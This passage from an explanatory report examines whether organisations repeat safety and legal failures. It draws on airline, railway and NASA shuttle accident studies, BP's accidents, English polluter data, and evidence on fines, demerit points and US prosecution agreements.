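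Breaches of safety rules may be more useful predictors, though the evidence has similar problems. The FAA describes a 1988 study by the consultancy GRA in which smaller US airlines with higher accident rates also faced more enforcement action, but major airlines showed no such relationship. It was also unclear whether the accidents or the enforcement came first, since inspectors may look harder for violations after an accident. To show that breaches predict accidents, researchers need to count only the breaches that inspectors found before the accidents.

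Dutch traffic records show a much stronger relationship. *Double the fines means double the chance of a road accident* (DutchNews, 2011) reports that the road safety institute SWOV compared fines with 115,000 number plates from accident records. Cars with nine fines a year were ten times as likely to be in an accident as cars with one. Some of this could be because people who drive further have more chances both to be fined and to crash. Several people may also share a car, although SWOV saw no reason to think so.

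The group with more than nine fines made up 0.5% of the population but was involved in 6% of accidents, about 12 times its share.

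## How organisations learn from failures and forget the lessons

A failure can make the next one less likely if the organisation changes in response. Suppose a refinery has a fire because managers postponed maintenance on a pump. To lower the risk of another, staff have to report what happened, and investigators have to trace the fire to the postponed maintenance. Managers then have to pay for regular maintenance, and their successors have to keep paying for it when money is short. If any of these steps fails, the risk may soon be as high as before.

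### Where learning breaks down

Many errors never come to managers' attention. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research on how people and organisations learn from mistakes, much of it from hospitals. Staff often keep quiet about an error because they do not trust managers to look for its true cause. Others assume, often wrongly, that their colleagues already know. Most errors also do no harm, as Dahlin points out in an article from Copenhagen Business School, so no accident draws attention to them.

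After an accident, investigators may look no further than the person closest to it. Dahlin and colleagues cite a re-examination of industrial accidents which found that operators were to blame for 30 to 40% of them, not the 70 to 80% that investigators had originally reported. A company that dismisses an operator for an accident with another cause leaves that cause in place. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures attributed to human error also use up much of an organisation's limited attention.

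Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, describe an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked more closely and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time. Disciplining them would not have changed the pressure to leave on schedule.

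Causes of failure are harder to find when outcomes are a poor guide to whether people did the right thing. A patient can die after excellent care or survive a serious mistake. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this may help explain why deaths from hospital errors have fallen little or not at all, while the risk of train accidents fell by 70% in about 25 years.

Managers may not act even when they know what caused a failure. New procedures cost money and disrupt routines, and overworked teams have little time to adopt them. Outside attention seems to help. Railways invested more in safety, for example by laying new track, after accidents that received more press coverage.

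A company can also become safer without learning much from its own failures. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum identify three other ways US freight railways could improve: copying how other railways responded to their accidents, following outside investigators' recommendations, and obeying new regulations. If regulation produced the improvement, a falling accident rate is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a failure that no regulator had studied.

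### Accident rates after a failure

Haunschild and Sullivan analysed 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They tested whether an airline's events over three years, with older events given less weight, predicted its event rate in the following year. Airlines with more past events had slightly lower rates when the researchers adjusted for size, age, profits and other differences. Each additional past event was associated with 0.041 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about 1% of the average rate of 4.07.

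The variety of causes mattered much more. The researchers sorted causes into 23 types and calculated an index of variety:

variety = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of causes that belong to each type. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four causes of different types scores 1.39. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 22% of the average. The same increase in variety across an airline's different events was associated with 1.66 fewer, or about 41%.

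Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes force an airline to look for deeper problems, as the de-icing and engine-cover accidents did. This is plausible, but airlines with more events also tended to have more varied causes (the correlation was 0.82), so the two effects are hard to separate. The largest airlines also did not benefit from variety. Airlines with many types of aircraft improved as the whole industry gained experience, which could reflect better technology and regulation.

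The study gives weaker evidence that airlines learn to avoid repeating the same error. Airlines with more past causes of a given type did not have fewer later causes of that type, except in accidents with a single cause, where each earlier cause of a type was associated with about 16% fewer later ones. Each earlier pilot error was associated with about 2% more later pilot errors.

Studies of other industries also report improvement after accidents, but they differ on which accidents lead to the most improvement. According to Dahlin and colleagues, Peter Madsen's 2009 study of coal mines found that risk fell further after accidents that cost more and caused worse injuries. Among airlines as a whole, those with more severe past events had higher event rates later, but the reverse was true for airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

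Baum and Dahlin studied the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007). When a railway's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it learned less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. The overseer of a company with an unusually bad record might therefore do more good by making it study its competitors' accidents than by asking for another internal review.

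Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) concluded that space launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* concludes that individuals, by contrast, learn less from failure than from success, although they do learn from mistakes when someone corrects them.

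### Improvement without learning

Regression to the mean could explain some of these results. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that it does not explain the fall in repeated causes among single-cause accidents, because it would have affected accidents with several causes too. This is a reasonable defence of that finding, but it does not apply to the rest of the study.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a different problem with the usual statistical method, which predicts each outcome from an organisation's total numbers of past successes and failures. This method can appear to show learning even when the data are random.

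A launch company that never learns and always has a 1% chance of failure can still look as if it learns from its failures. Each run of successes ends with a failure, so among launches with the same number of past failures, only the last one fails, when the company has had the most successes. In a model that estimates the effects of past successes and past failures, past successes therefore seem to raise the risk. Because the company's risk is not really rising over time, the model offsets this by giving past failures the opposite effect.

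The method gave statistically significant results in most of 1,000 simulated datasets that contained no learning. The false pattern was close to Madsen and Desai's finding that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the launch, railway and airline studies among those that used similar models. It does not re-analyse them, and it says their other adjustments may have reduced the problem.

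The airline study may be less affected by the statistical problem than the launch study. It counted only the past three years of events, which is close to the remedy *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends. Older airlines also had lower accident rates in its data, whereas the problem would tend to make them look worse.

Data on US liver transplants show the effect of the error. With the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the apparent learning was only about half as large as in data where deaths had been assigned at random. A second test, on more than 111,000 transplants, looked only at whether the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day. If so, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.74 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of 1.1%. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

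This is evidence against quick learning, but the test could have missed slower learning. It went back at most ten transplants, or about three months at the average hospital, and a hospital may need longer than that to investigate a death and retrain its surgeons.

Regression to the mean cannot explain every decline in accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce Rose's accident rates for large US airlines, which fell at all 11 airlines with figures for both 1957–60 and 1981–86. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8. Regression to the mean alone would have raised the best airlines' rates towards the average, but even Braniff, which had the lowest rate at the start, went from 7.9 to 4.0. The improvement was therefore real, but the airlines' own failures may have contributed little to it, since aircraft and regulation also changed.

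To show that failures cause improvement, researchers need a comparison that does not select organisations for their bad luck. It helps to study the effect of other companies' accidents, because a competitor's crash does not mean that a railway's own record has been unusually bad. Researchers would still have to allow for industry-wide improvements. Another option is to compare organisations that made the same error with different results. If two plants leave the same valve open and only one has an explosion, the difference is due to chance. If plants that had explosions later became safer than plants that did not, regression to the mean would therefore be an unlikely explanation. In any design, researchers can also check their method on simulated data with no learning, as *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* does.

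### How lessons fade

Attention to safety may rise after a serious failure and then gradually decline. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed this theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They then tested it on drug companies, which is more convincing than testing it on the case that suggested it.

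UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies studied had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win approval for a new one and having to add a prominent warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials, but this extra caution declined over time. Polidoro said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals.

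The researchers say the decline happens because staff who remember the failure leave, new executives have other priorities, investors want growth, and a long period without serious errors makes people complacent. But patents and trials measure what companies pay attention to, not how safe their drugs are. Regulators may also have demanded some of the extra testing, in which case it would have ended when the demands did.

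It is not clear how long lessons last. In the airline study, the model fitted best when events from the previous year had full weight, events from two years earlier had two thirds, and events from three years earlier had one third. This suggests that most of the benefit disappears within a few years, although other weightings gave similar results. Madsen and Desai's finding that lessons from failure outlast lessons from success is consistent with this, since both could fade.

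If organisations forget, several years without a failure could be a bad sign as well as a good one. Among financial advisers, the risk of new misconduct was highest in the first year after an offence and then fell. In an organisation that forgets, the risk could instead be lowest soon after a failure, while managers are still worried, and rise later. A two-year repeat rate like the EPA's would then miss many later relapses. An overseer can check whether the changes made after the failure are still in place, instead of relying on the number of years since.

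### Why near misses can breed confidence

A near miss gives an organisation a chance to learn before anyone is hurt. Dahlin and colleagues describe a study in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from their actual failures. Failed banks disappear, but banks that recover can show others what went wrong and how they fixed it. People learn from a near miss only if they see it as a failure they narrowly avoided. If they see it as a success, they may become less careful.

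NASA made this mistake before both shuttle losses. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch when rubber O-ring seals failed in a booster rocket. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, after insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle's designers had not expected either problem, but both had occurred on earlier flights. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which images showed that part.

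After each problem first occurred, engineers decided that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. They then counted each safe return as evidence that it was safe to fly again, and gradually accepted worse damage. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit and damaged part of a booster. Managers gave it a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same place. They set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

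Safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than NASA assumed. If a fault has a one-in-20 chance of destroying the vehicle each time it occurs, the vehicle still has about a 60% chance of surviving it ten times. If engineers first thought the fault was equally likely to be harmless or this dangerous, ten safe returns should make them only about 63% sure that it was harmless. The damage was also evidence that the shuttle was not working as designed. The board found that engineers understood what was happening to the O-rings and the foam but never understood why it was happening.

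When NASA found wiring faults and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle, it stopped launches to fix them, sometimes for months. Problems with the O-rings and foam seemed less urgent because engineers looked at each incident separately, and several normal flights usually followed. Foam damage also looked like a routine repair because NASA already budgeted for replacing the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. An overseer who asks for near-miss reports should also ask for trends, because each event may look minor on its own.

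### What NASA changed after Challenger

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended many changes, and NASA made many of them. The Columbia board found that some of these changes had not gone far enough and that later decisions had undone others.

| Problem at the time of Challenger | Situation before the loss of Columbia |
|---|---|
| Technical warnings did not reach senior managers | NASA had reorganised the programme, but later decisions undid the changes |
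| Reviews before each launch approved flights with known faults | NASA had altered the reviews but not their basic structure |
| Safety staff had too little independence, and budget cuts had reduced their numbers | NASA had cut safety staff again, and those who remained depended on the programme they were supposed to check |
| Managers ran an experimental vehicle on a tight schedule | Schedule pressure had returned, with a deadline for the International Space Station |

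Much of the forgetting happened through ordinary decisions to save money. NASA gave contractors more work and cut the staff who supervised them, assuming that the contractors would take more responsibility for safety. As a result, it relied more on contractors' judgement but was less able to check it. The board blamed NASA's managers, and also blamed the White House and Congress for setting strict budgets and ambitious goals.

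The reforms after Challenger may have made the problem harder to see. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the number of changes had encouraged people to believe that the shuttle was safe and that they understood the foam problem. It also warned against relying on dismissals, since replacing people after an accident can give the false impression that the organisation has dealt with the cause.

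NASA's run of 87 safe flights between the two losses was also misleading. If every flight had carried the same risk, at the overall rate of two losses in 113 flights, there would still have been about a 21% chance of 87 safe flights in a row. The run was therefore weak evidence that NASA had become much safer after Challenger.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia counts as a repeat of Challenger if an overseer classifies failures by root cause, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had again accepted a known fault under pressure to keep to a schedule. The foam strike was a new kind of failure if the overseer classifies by hazard, as OSHA does.

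The board's explanation is persuasive because it rests on documents from before the accident, including records of the changing classifications of foam damage and the postponed deadline. But the investigators knew the outcome and were looking for parallels with Challenger. They also did not compare NASA with organisations that had similar budget cuts and schedule pressure but no disaster. The case shows in detail how an organisation can lose the lessons of a failure, but it covers only one organisation and two accidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

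## Which conditions predict a repeat

Budget cuts and schedule pressure contributed to NASA forgetting the lessons of Challenger, but many organisations cut budgets without having a second disaster. To find out which conditions raise the risk, researchers have compared large numbers of companies by size, industry, finances and leadership. Most of these studies compare companies that broke the law with companies that did not. An overseer dealing with a company that has already failed needs studies that compare companies that failed only once with companies that failed again.

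The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 heavily indebted companies break a safety rule, and 60 of those 200 later break another. Among 1,000 companies with little debt, 100 break a rule and 30 of those later break another. The heavily indebted companies are twice as likely to break a rule and twice as likely to become repeat offenders. But the repeat rate is 30% in both groups, so once a company has broken a rule, its level of debt does not help predict whether it will break another.

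### Repeat polluters in England

*Pinpointing Persistent Polluters* (Hunter, 2023) compared one-time and repeat offenders. It used data on the actions that the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, took against companies from 2000 to 2016. Of the 2,952 companies in the final sample, 528 (18%) had more than one offence. Hunter counted all the breaches from one incident as a single offence.

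The analysis used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a repeat when the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of a repeat divided by the chance of no repeat. Large companies had almost three times the odds of reoffending. The paper describes them as almost three times as likely to reoffend, which exaggerates the difference in risk. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a chance of a repeat, assuming a 15% chance in the comparison group.

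| Characteristic | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | Small and medium companies | 2.985 | 35% |
| Utility | Professional and administrative companies | 2.586 | 31% |
| Up to three years old at first recorded offence | Older companies | 1.707 | 23% |
| Trade or transport company | Professional and administrative companies | 0.591 | 9% |

On this assumption, large companies are about 2.3 times as likely to repeat as smaller ones. If the effects of size and sector simply combine, a large utility would have about a 58% chance of repeating. Manufacturing, construction and service companies were not clearly more or less likely to repeat than professional and administrative ones.

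Some of the effect of size probably arises because large companies tend to have more sites, which the model did not adjust for. Utilities also have more opportunities to pollute, because many of them treat sewage. WildFish's *Buying a way out?* (2024), a campaign group's report, describes English water companies repeating very similar offences, so the pattern isn't only one of unrelated mishaps. But Hunter points out that regulators may watch utilities more closely and so find more of their offences. This gap in scrutiny has probably grown, since the Environment Agency tripled its inspections of wastewater works to more than 4,650 in 2024–25, according to Gordons' *Environment Agency publishes second Chief Regulator Report* (2025).

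The result for new companies has several possible explanations. Dealing with the regulator may use up money and time that a young company needs to comply (state dependence). Alternatively, whatever led to the first offence, such as strong competition, may continue. The starting date of the records could also exaggerate the difference. About 71% of the companies existed before 2000, and some that appear to have offended once may have had earlier offences that the data missed. Counting those offences would turn some older companies into repeat offenders and narrow the gap.

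The 18% repeat share is uncertain. Hunter dropped 644 companies that did not appear in a business database, most of which had only one offence. If all of them had offended only once, the repeat share would be about 15%. But Hunter also treated companies with different names as separate offenders even when they shared directors or an address, which could hide repeats. The study also had no fixed observation period.

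Courts had fined 59% of the companies for their first offence, but neither a fine nor its size predicted whether a company would reoffend. The fines may still have had an effect. If courts fined the companies most likely to reoffend, similar repeat rates among fined and unfined companies could mean that the fines worked. The result does fit the wider evidence in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), which found no significant deterrent effect on companies from punitive sanctions alone.

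### Whether finances separate repeat offenders from the rest

Hunter could not test whether financial trouble predicted a repeat in the 2023 study, because fewer than 10% of the companies had published even basic financial data. Hunter returned to the subject in *Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation* (2025), which covered 445 companies that had violated environmental rules once between 2010 and 2021, 1,826 that had violated them more than once, and 4,500 with no recorded violations.

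Violators tended to have higher current liabilities (debts due within a year), lower assets, lower net income and a lower return on capital employed (profit relative to long-term funding). These could be signs of financial strain. The result for assets is consistent with the finding that large companies repeat more often. The model holds the other measures constant, so lower assets mean fewer resources to cover the same short-term debts, as well as a smaller company.

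More surprisingly, violators had a higher return on equity, which is profit divided by the value of the shareholders' stake. This ratio can rise because losses have shrunk the stake, which leaves the company in a weaker position. A profit of £10 million on a stake of £50 million is a return of 20%, but if earlier losses had reduced the stake to £25 million, the same profit would be a return of 40%.

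These five measures moved in the same direction for one-time and repeat violators. Finances therefore help to distinguish violators from compliant companies, but there is no clear sign that they distinguish companies that repeat from companies that don't. The model estimates two coefficients for each measure, both relative to compliant companies. The effect on repeating is the difference between them:

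effect on the log odds of repeating instead of violating once = coefficient for repeat violators − coefficient for one-time violators

If the coefficient for current liabilities were 0.5 for both repeat and one-time violators, the difference would be zero, as in the example of indebted companies, and current liabilities would have no effect on repeats. If it were 0.8 for repeat violators and 0.3 for one-time violators, a one-unit rise in the measure would increase the odds of repeating by about 65%. Positive coefficients in both groups are therefore compatible with either a substantial effect on repeats or none.

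In the 2025 sample, being a utility was the only characteristic associated with repeat violations but not with single ones. This agrees with the 2023 study. However, the 2025 sample had only about a quarter as many one-time violators as repeat violators, which makes an effect on single violations harder to detect.

Repeat offenders made up 18% of offenders in the first study and 80% in the second. The first study covers 17 years and the second only 12, so a longer observation period cannot explain the second's higher share. The second study may have counted breaches from the same incident separately. Because it required financial data, its sample may also have favoured large companies, which publish fuller accounts and repeat more often. The 80% is therefore not a reliable base rate for polluters in general.

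In *The Criminology of Regulation* (2026), Simpson and van Rooij describe Hunter's results as a possible challenge to regulators who concentrate on past offenders. If financial strain precedes a first offence, regulators could try to prevent that offence by watching companies in financial difficulty. This seems worth trying, but most of the companies they watched would probably be innocent. Circular Online's *Chief regulator calls for Environment Agency to have “more teeth”* reports that 93% of more than 14,000 businesses comply with their environmental permits, whereas violators make up 34% of Hunter's sample. A warning sign that doubled the odds of a violation would raise the chance from 34% to 50% in the sample, but only from 7% to 13% among permit holders. The results also don't justify ignoring past offences, because Hunter did not test whether finances predict violations better than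 a company's record does.

### How strong the evidence is for each condition

Most of the evidence on other conditions comes from studies in the review by Kluin and colleagues. Baucus and Near (1991) found that most of their predictors worked in much the same way for different types of offence, with a few exceptions for antitrust. Their model also fitted better when it included companies' earlier offences. Kedia and colleagues (2017) studied the risk of misreported accounts, among other things, at 4,621 US companies. Simpson and Koper (1997) examined how a change of chief executive affected antitrust violations at 43 US manufacturers between 1928 and 1981.

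Other researchers have studied investor pressure and how companies are run. Block and colleagues (2006) and Mishina and colleagues (2010) studied large US manufacturers. Prechel and Zheng (2016) studied 73 finance, insurance and property companies, and Kesner and colleagues (1986) studied the boards of 384 large US companies. On culture, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* combines more than 30 years of research on why people make unethical decisions at work.

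The table lists the conditions with the strongest evidence first. Most of the studies measure whether a company offended at all or in a given year, so they mix first offences with repeats. Only Hunter's two studies separate them.

| Condition | Studies | Direction | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Hunter (2023), Baucus and Near, and ten others | Large companies offend and repeat more | They have more sites, and may have fewer offences per site |
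| Industry | Hunter (2023), Hunter (2025), Baucus and Near, and at least ten others | Some industries offend more; utilities repeat more in England | Studies disagree about the worst industries, and regulators watch some more closely |
| Age | Hunter (2023), Kedia and colleagues | New companies repeat more; young ones have a higher risk of misreporting | Two other studies found no effect after allowing for companies' complexity |
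| Financial strain | Hunter (2025) and several others | Usually more offences | Some studies link offences to growth or high profits; no clear effect on repeats |
| Pressure to meet targets | Block and colleagues, Mishina and colleagues | More offences | The two studies probably share many of the same companies |
| Change of chief executive | Simpson and Koper | Fewer offences | One small study of one kind of offence |
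| High executive pay | Kedia and colleagues, Prechel and Zheng | More financial misconduct | May not apply to safety |
| Board | Block and colleagues, Mishina and colleagues, Kesner and colleagues | More offences with larger boards; no effect from outside directors | Board size may reflect a company's complexity |
| Culture | *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* | More unethical decisions in a poor ethical environment | Concerns individuals' decisions, not companies' repeats |

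Size is the best-supported condition, but even there the result depends on the measure. In Simpson, Garner and Gibbs's study of water pollution permits, companies with more facilities had more violations but a lower rate of violations. A study of 19 US coal companies found no relationship between size and environmental violations.

Financial strain and strong growth can both plausibly lead to offences. A company short of money may postpone maintenance, while a successful one may break the law to keep meeting investors' expectations. Mishina and colleagues emphasise the risk from success, which they link to high aspirations and public prominence. Strain seems more relevant to safety. The airlines Rose studied had slightly more accidents after less profitable years, although that result concerns accidents in general, not repeats.

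The evidence on chief executives would be very useful if it held up, because a change of leadership is one of the first things a company can offer after a failure. Simpson and Koper found fewer offences after a change, and more under chief executives from finance or administration. But boards may replace a chief executive after an unusually bad year, so some of the improvement could be regression to the mean. Price-fixing also relies on personal contacts between competitors, so it may end when an executive leaves, but physical hazards such as corroded pipes would remain.

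Results about boards need particular caution because researchers can test so many board characteristics. Kluin and colleagues report one study that found more offending at companies with exactly one woman on the board. This may have a real explanation, but some results like this will occur by chance. If researchers ran independent tests of 20 irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% significance level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would appear to matter.

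### BP and the uncorrected cause

An overseer might learn more from whether a company has removed the cause of its last failure than from the company's characteristics, though those are fairly easy to record. A repeat should be more likely if the cause is still there. The oil company BP, a prominent example, had three major accidents in just over five years.

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed failings at every level of the company, including cost-cutting and pressure to keep producing. The board also found that managers had taken a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, although that rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

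In March 2006, a corroded pipeline leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil at BP's Prudhoe Bay field in Alaska. The following year Carolyn Merritt, chair of the US Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that nearly all the root causes identified in Alaska had strong parallels at Texas City. In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven workers and releasing oil into the sea for 87 days. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, and workers had misread a test that should have revealed the problem. A presidential commission found that many of the decisions that increased the risk had also saved time and money.

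Whether these accidents share a cause depends on how broadly the overseer defines the cause. An overfilled tower, a corroded pipe and a failed cement seal are different hazards. All three fit a broader description, that managers saved money or time by doing less to prevent major accidents. But that description would also fit many accidents at other companies, and probably many companies that have had no major accident.

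The Alaska leak came less than a year after the Texas City explosion, and the corrosion had developed over a much longer period. BP had little time to correct a fault across the whole company, so the leak suggests that the fault was widespread, not that BP had failed to learn from the explosion.

Deepwater Horizon is a better test because BP had five years to change beforehand. It had also replaced its chief executive in 2007, and the new one, Tony Hayward, had promised to concentrate on safety. However, the commission also blamed Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and concluded that the underlying problems extended across the industry. If competitors had the same problems, those problems cannot explain why the blowout happened to BP rather than to one of them.

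The clearest evidence of an uncorrected fault comes from Texas City. In 2009, OSHA proposed fines of about $87 million, largely because it found that BP had not fixed hazards it had agreed to fix after the 2005 explosion. BP disputed this. The refinery had no other explosion on that scale before BP sold it in 2013, but this is only weak evidence that the faults were harmless.

BP's size also makes it easy to find earlier failures in hindsight. Process Engineering's *Repeat offenders take the shine off pollution reductions* lists a subsidiary, BP Oil (UK), among the significant repeat polluters of 2002, with fines of £60,000. The same list includes three water companies and the supermarket chain Tesco. Nothing connects BP Oil (UK)'s offences to the Texas City refinery, but after the disaster there they could look like an early warning, whereas nobody now sees Tesco's fines that way.

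BP is therefore consistent with the claim that an uncorrected cause predicts recurrence, but it is weak evidence for it, mainly because people study BP for having failed again. Suppose that 100 companies have a serious accident, 80 of them leave its cause in place, and ten have another accident. If leaving the cause in place made no difference, about eight of those ten would still have an uncorrected cause. Someone who studied only the ten could conclude that the uncorrected cause explained the repeats. Comparing them with the other 90 companies would reveal the mistake, since about 72 of those (also 80%) would have left the cause in place too.

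A proper test would start with every company that had a serious accident. Before learning which companies failed again, researchers would judge whether each had corrected the cause. They would then compare the two groups' repeat rates. If nine of the 80 companies with an uncorrected cause had another accident, compared with one of the other 20, the rates would be 11% and 5%, so leaving the cause in place would have more than doubled the risk. But nine of the ten companies that failed again would have an uncorrected cause, when eight would be expected if correcting it made no difference. Case studies of repeat failures could never detect a difference that small.

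## Whether penalties and monitoring reduce repeats

As with the fines on Hunter's English polluters, it is hard to tell whether penalties, closer monitoring, or a combination of the two prevents repeats, because courts and regulators tend to treat the worst offenders most severely. The most useful studies compare similar companies that authorities treated differently.

### How each tool should work

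| Tool | How it should prevent a repeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Makes an offence cost more than it gains | Shareholders pay, not the people responsible |
| Criminal conviction | Threatens the company's contracts, licences and reputation | Prosecutors seldom require specific reforms |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Requires reforms and keeps the threat of prosecution | Prosecutors may not carry out the threat |
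| Outside monitor | Checks the reforms and reports to the authorities | The monitor eventually leaves |
| Inspection | Finds hazards and makes the company correct them | Most workplaces rarely have one |
| Publicity | Lets workers, customers and others react | They may have little power over the company |
| Penalty on individuals | Makes the people who took the decision bear the cost | It is often hard to prove who they were |

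In the standard economic theory, a fine deters an offence if the company expects to lose more than it gains:

chance of detection × fine > gain from the offence

If a company saves $10 million by skipping maintenance and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $30 million to deter it. A court may be unable to impose a fine that large because the law sets a lower maximum or the fine would bankrupt the company.

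Any of these tools can also deter other companies, which is valuable but separate from stopping the offender from failing again. Some of the best studies measure only the effect on other companies.

### Fines and large companies

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) compared US public companies that federal authorities prosecuted once between 2001 and 2018 with those they prosecuted more than once. The repeat offenders were much larger. Their fines were about twice as high on average, but smaller relative to revenue and market value. Lund and Sarin suggest that large companies may regard such fines as trivial.

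This is plausible, but the comparison cannot show that low fines caused the repeats, because large companies also have more opportunities to offend. In the standard theory, the fine needed to deter an offence does not depend on the company's size, so a fine of more than $30 million should deter the skipped maintenance at both a small company and a large one. Size matters if senior managers at a large company barely notice the fine, or if the company gains more from its offences.

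Penalties may have little effect on shareholders either. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin report that a company's share price usually recovers soon after prosecutors file charges, and tends to rise when they announce the fine. Lund and Sarin therefore recommend pursuing the responsible individuals, including executives who made the crime possible. But only 34% of the agreements that prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014 came with charges against individuals, most of them junior employees.

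There is little direct evidence that punishing individuals stops their companies from reoffending. Convicted cartel members in the United States appear not to have reoffended since courts there began imprisoning foreign executives. This is consistent with such an effect, but there is no comparison group.

In 1992, Simpson and Koper studied 38 companies that had been charged at least once with a serious antitrust offence, such as running a cartel, between 1928 and 1981, and modelled how long each took to reoffend. They found some signs that companies reoffended less after a guilty verdict, and after Congress turned antitrust crimes from misdemeanours into felonies. But these results were fragile, and a company's industry mattered much more than the risk or severity of punishment.

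### Fines compared with licence points

Speeding drivers provide a cleaner test, because there are many of them and cameras record their offences. In Queensland, Australia, drivers who collect 12 demerit points within three years can lose their licences. On 1 July 2022, the state raised fines in every speed band, but it raised demerit points only for drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, from one point to three.

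*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) compared drivers caught by fixed cameras in the 150 days before a change in penalties with those caught in the 150 days after. In the band where penalty points rose, the share who reoffended within a year fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8%. In the other bands, where only fines rose, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about two percentage points from higher fines alone.

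The extra points may not explain the whole difference, because the fine also rose more in the 11–12 km/h band, by A$248, compared with A$104 in the band below and A$156 in the band above.

Some drivers also seem to have avoided the points instead of slowing down. Mobile cameras do not always show who is driving, and the registered owner can name someone else as the driver. After the change, owners did this 30 to 60% more often in the band where points rose, although the jump at the date of the change was not statistically significant by itself. Companies could similarly avoid harsher penalties, for example by arranging for a small subsidiary to plead guilty.

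A company's closest equivalent to licence points is a record that could eventually lead regulators to revoke its permission to operate. This threat may be credible for a small haulage firm, but it is much less credible for an electricity company whose customers have no other supplier.

### Agreements instead of convictions

Since the early 2000s, US prosecutors have often settled with large companies through deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid conviction if it meets certain conditions. In *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2019) counted 38 companies that had faced new federal criminal enforcement after such an agreement. These companies had 78 (15%) of the 535 agreements made since 1992. Claypool concluded that the agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again.

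The count shows that some companies reoffended, but not that the agreements failed. If each of the other 457 agreements was with a different company, about 8% of 495 companies faced new enforcement. That would be a good result if 12% of similar companies reoffended after a conviction, and a poor one if only 4% did. The companies compared would have to be of similar size, since 36 of the 38 had been among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. They would also have to be observed for the same length of time, because some of the agreements were only months old.

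Claypool's evidence on enforcement is more damaging, and it can be interpreted without a comparison group. Twelve of the 38 companies faced new criminal enforcement before their earlier agreement expired, and another nine within 18 months of its end. Prosecutors did not penalise any of the 21 for breaching the agreement. Across all 535 agreements, they had acted on a breach only seven times, and in four of those cases they just extended the agreement. The threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter a company that expects prosecutors not to carry it out.

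Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, used a comparison group. It covered 127 deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 guilty pleas by US public companies, and estimated how each company's yearly chance of misconduct changed after its first settlement, allowing for trends that affected all the companies.

| Type of misconduct | Change after an agreement | Change after a guilty plea | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
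|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes that led to federal prosecution | −14 points | +2 points | 4% |
| The same, for companies first prosecuted for financial crimes | −18 points | −21 points | 89% |
| Accounting misconduct that led to action by the securities regulator | −8 points | 0 | 12% |
| Violations of other regulations | +7 points | 0 | 12% |

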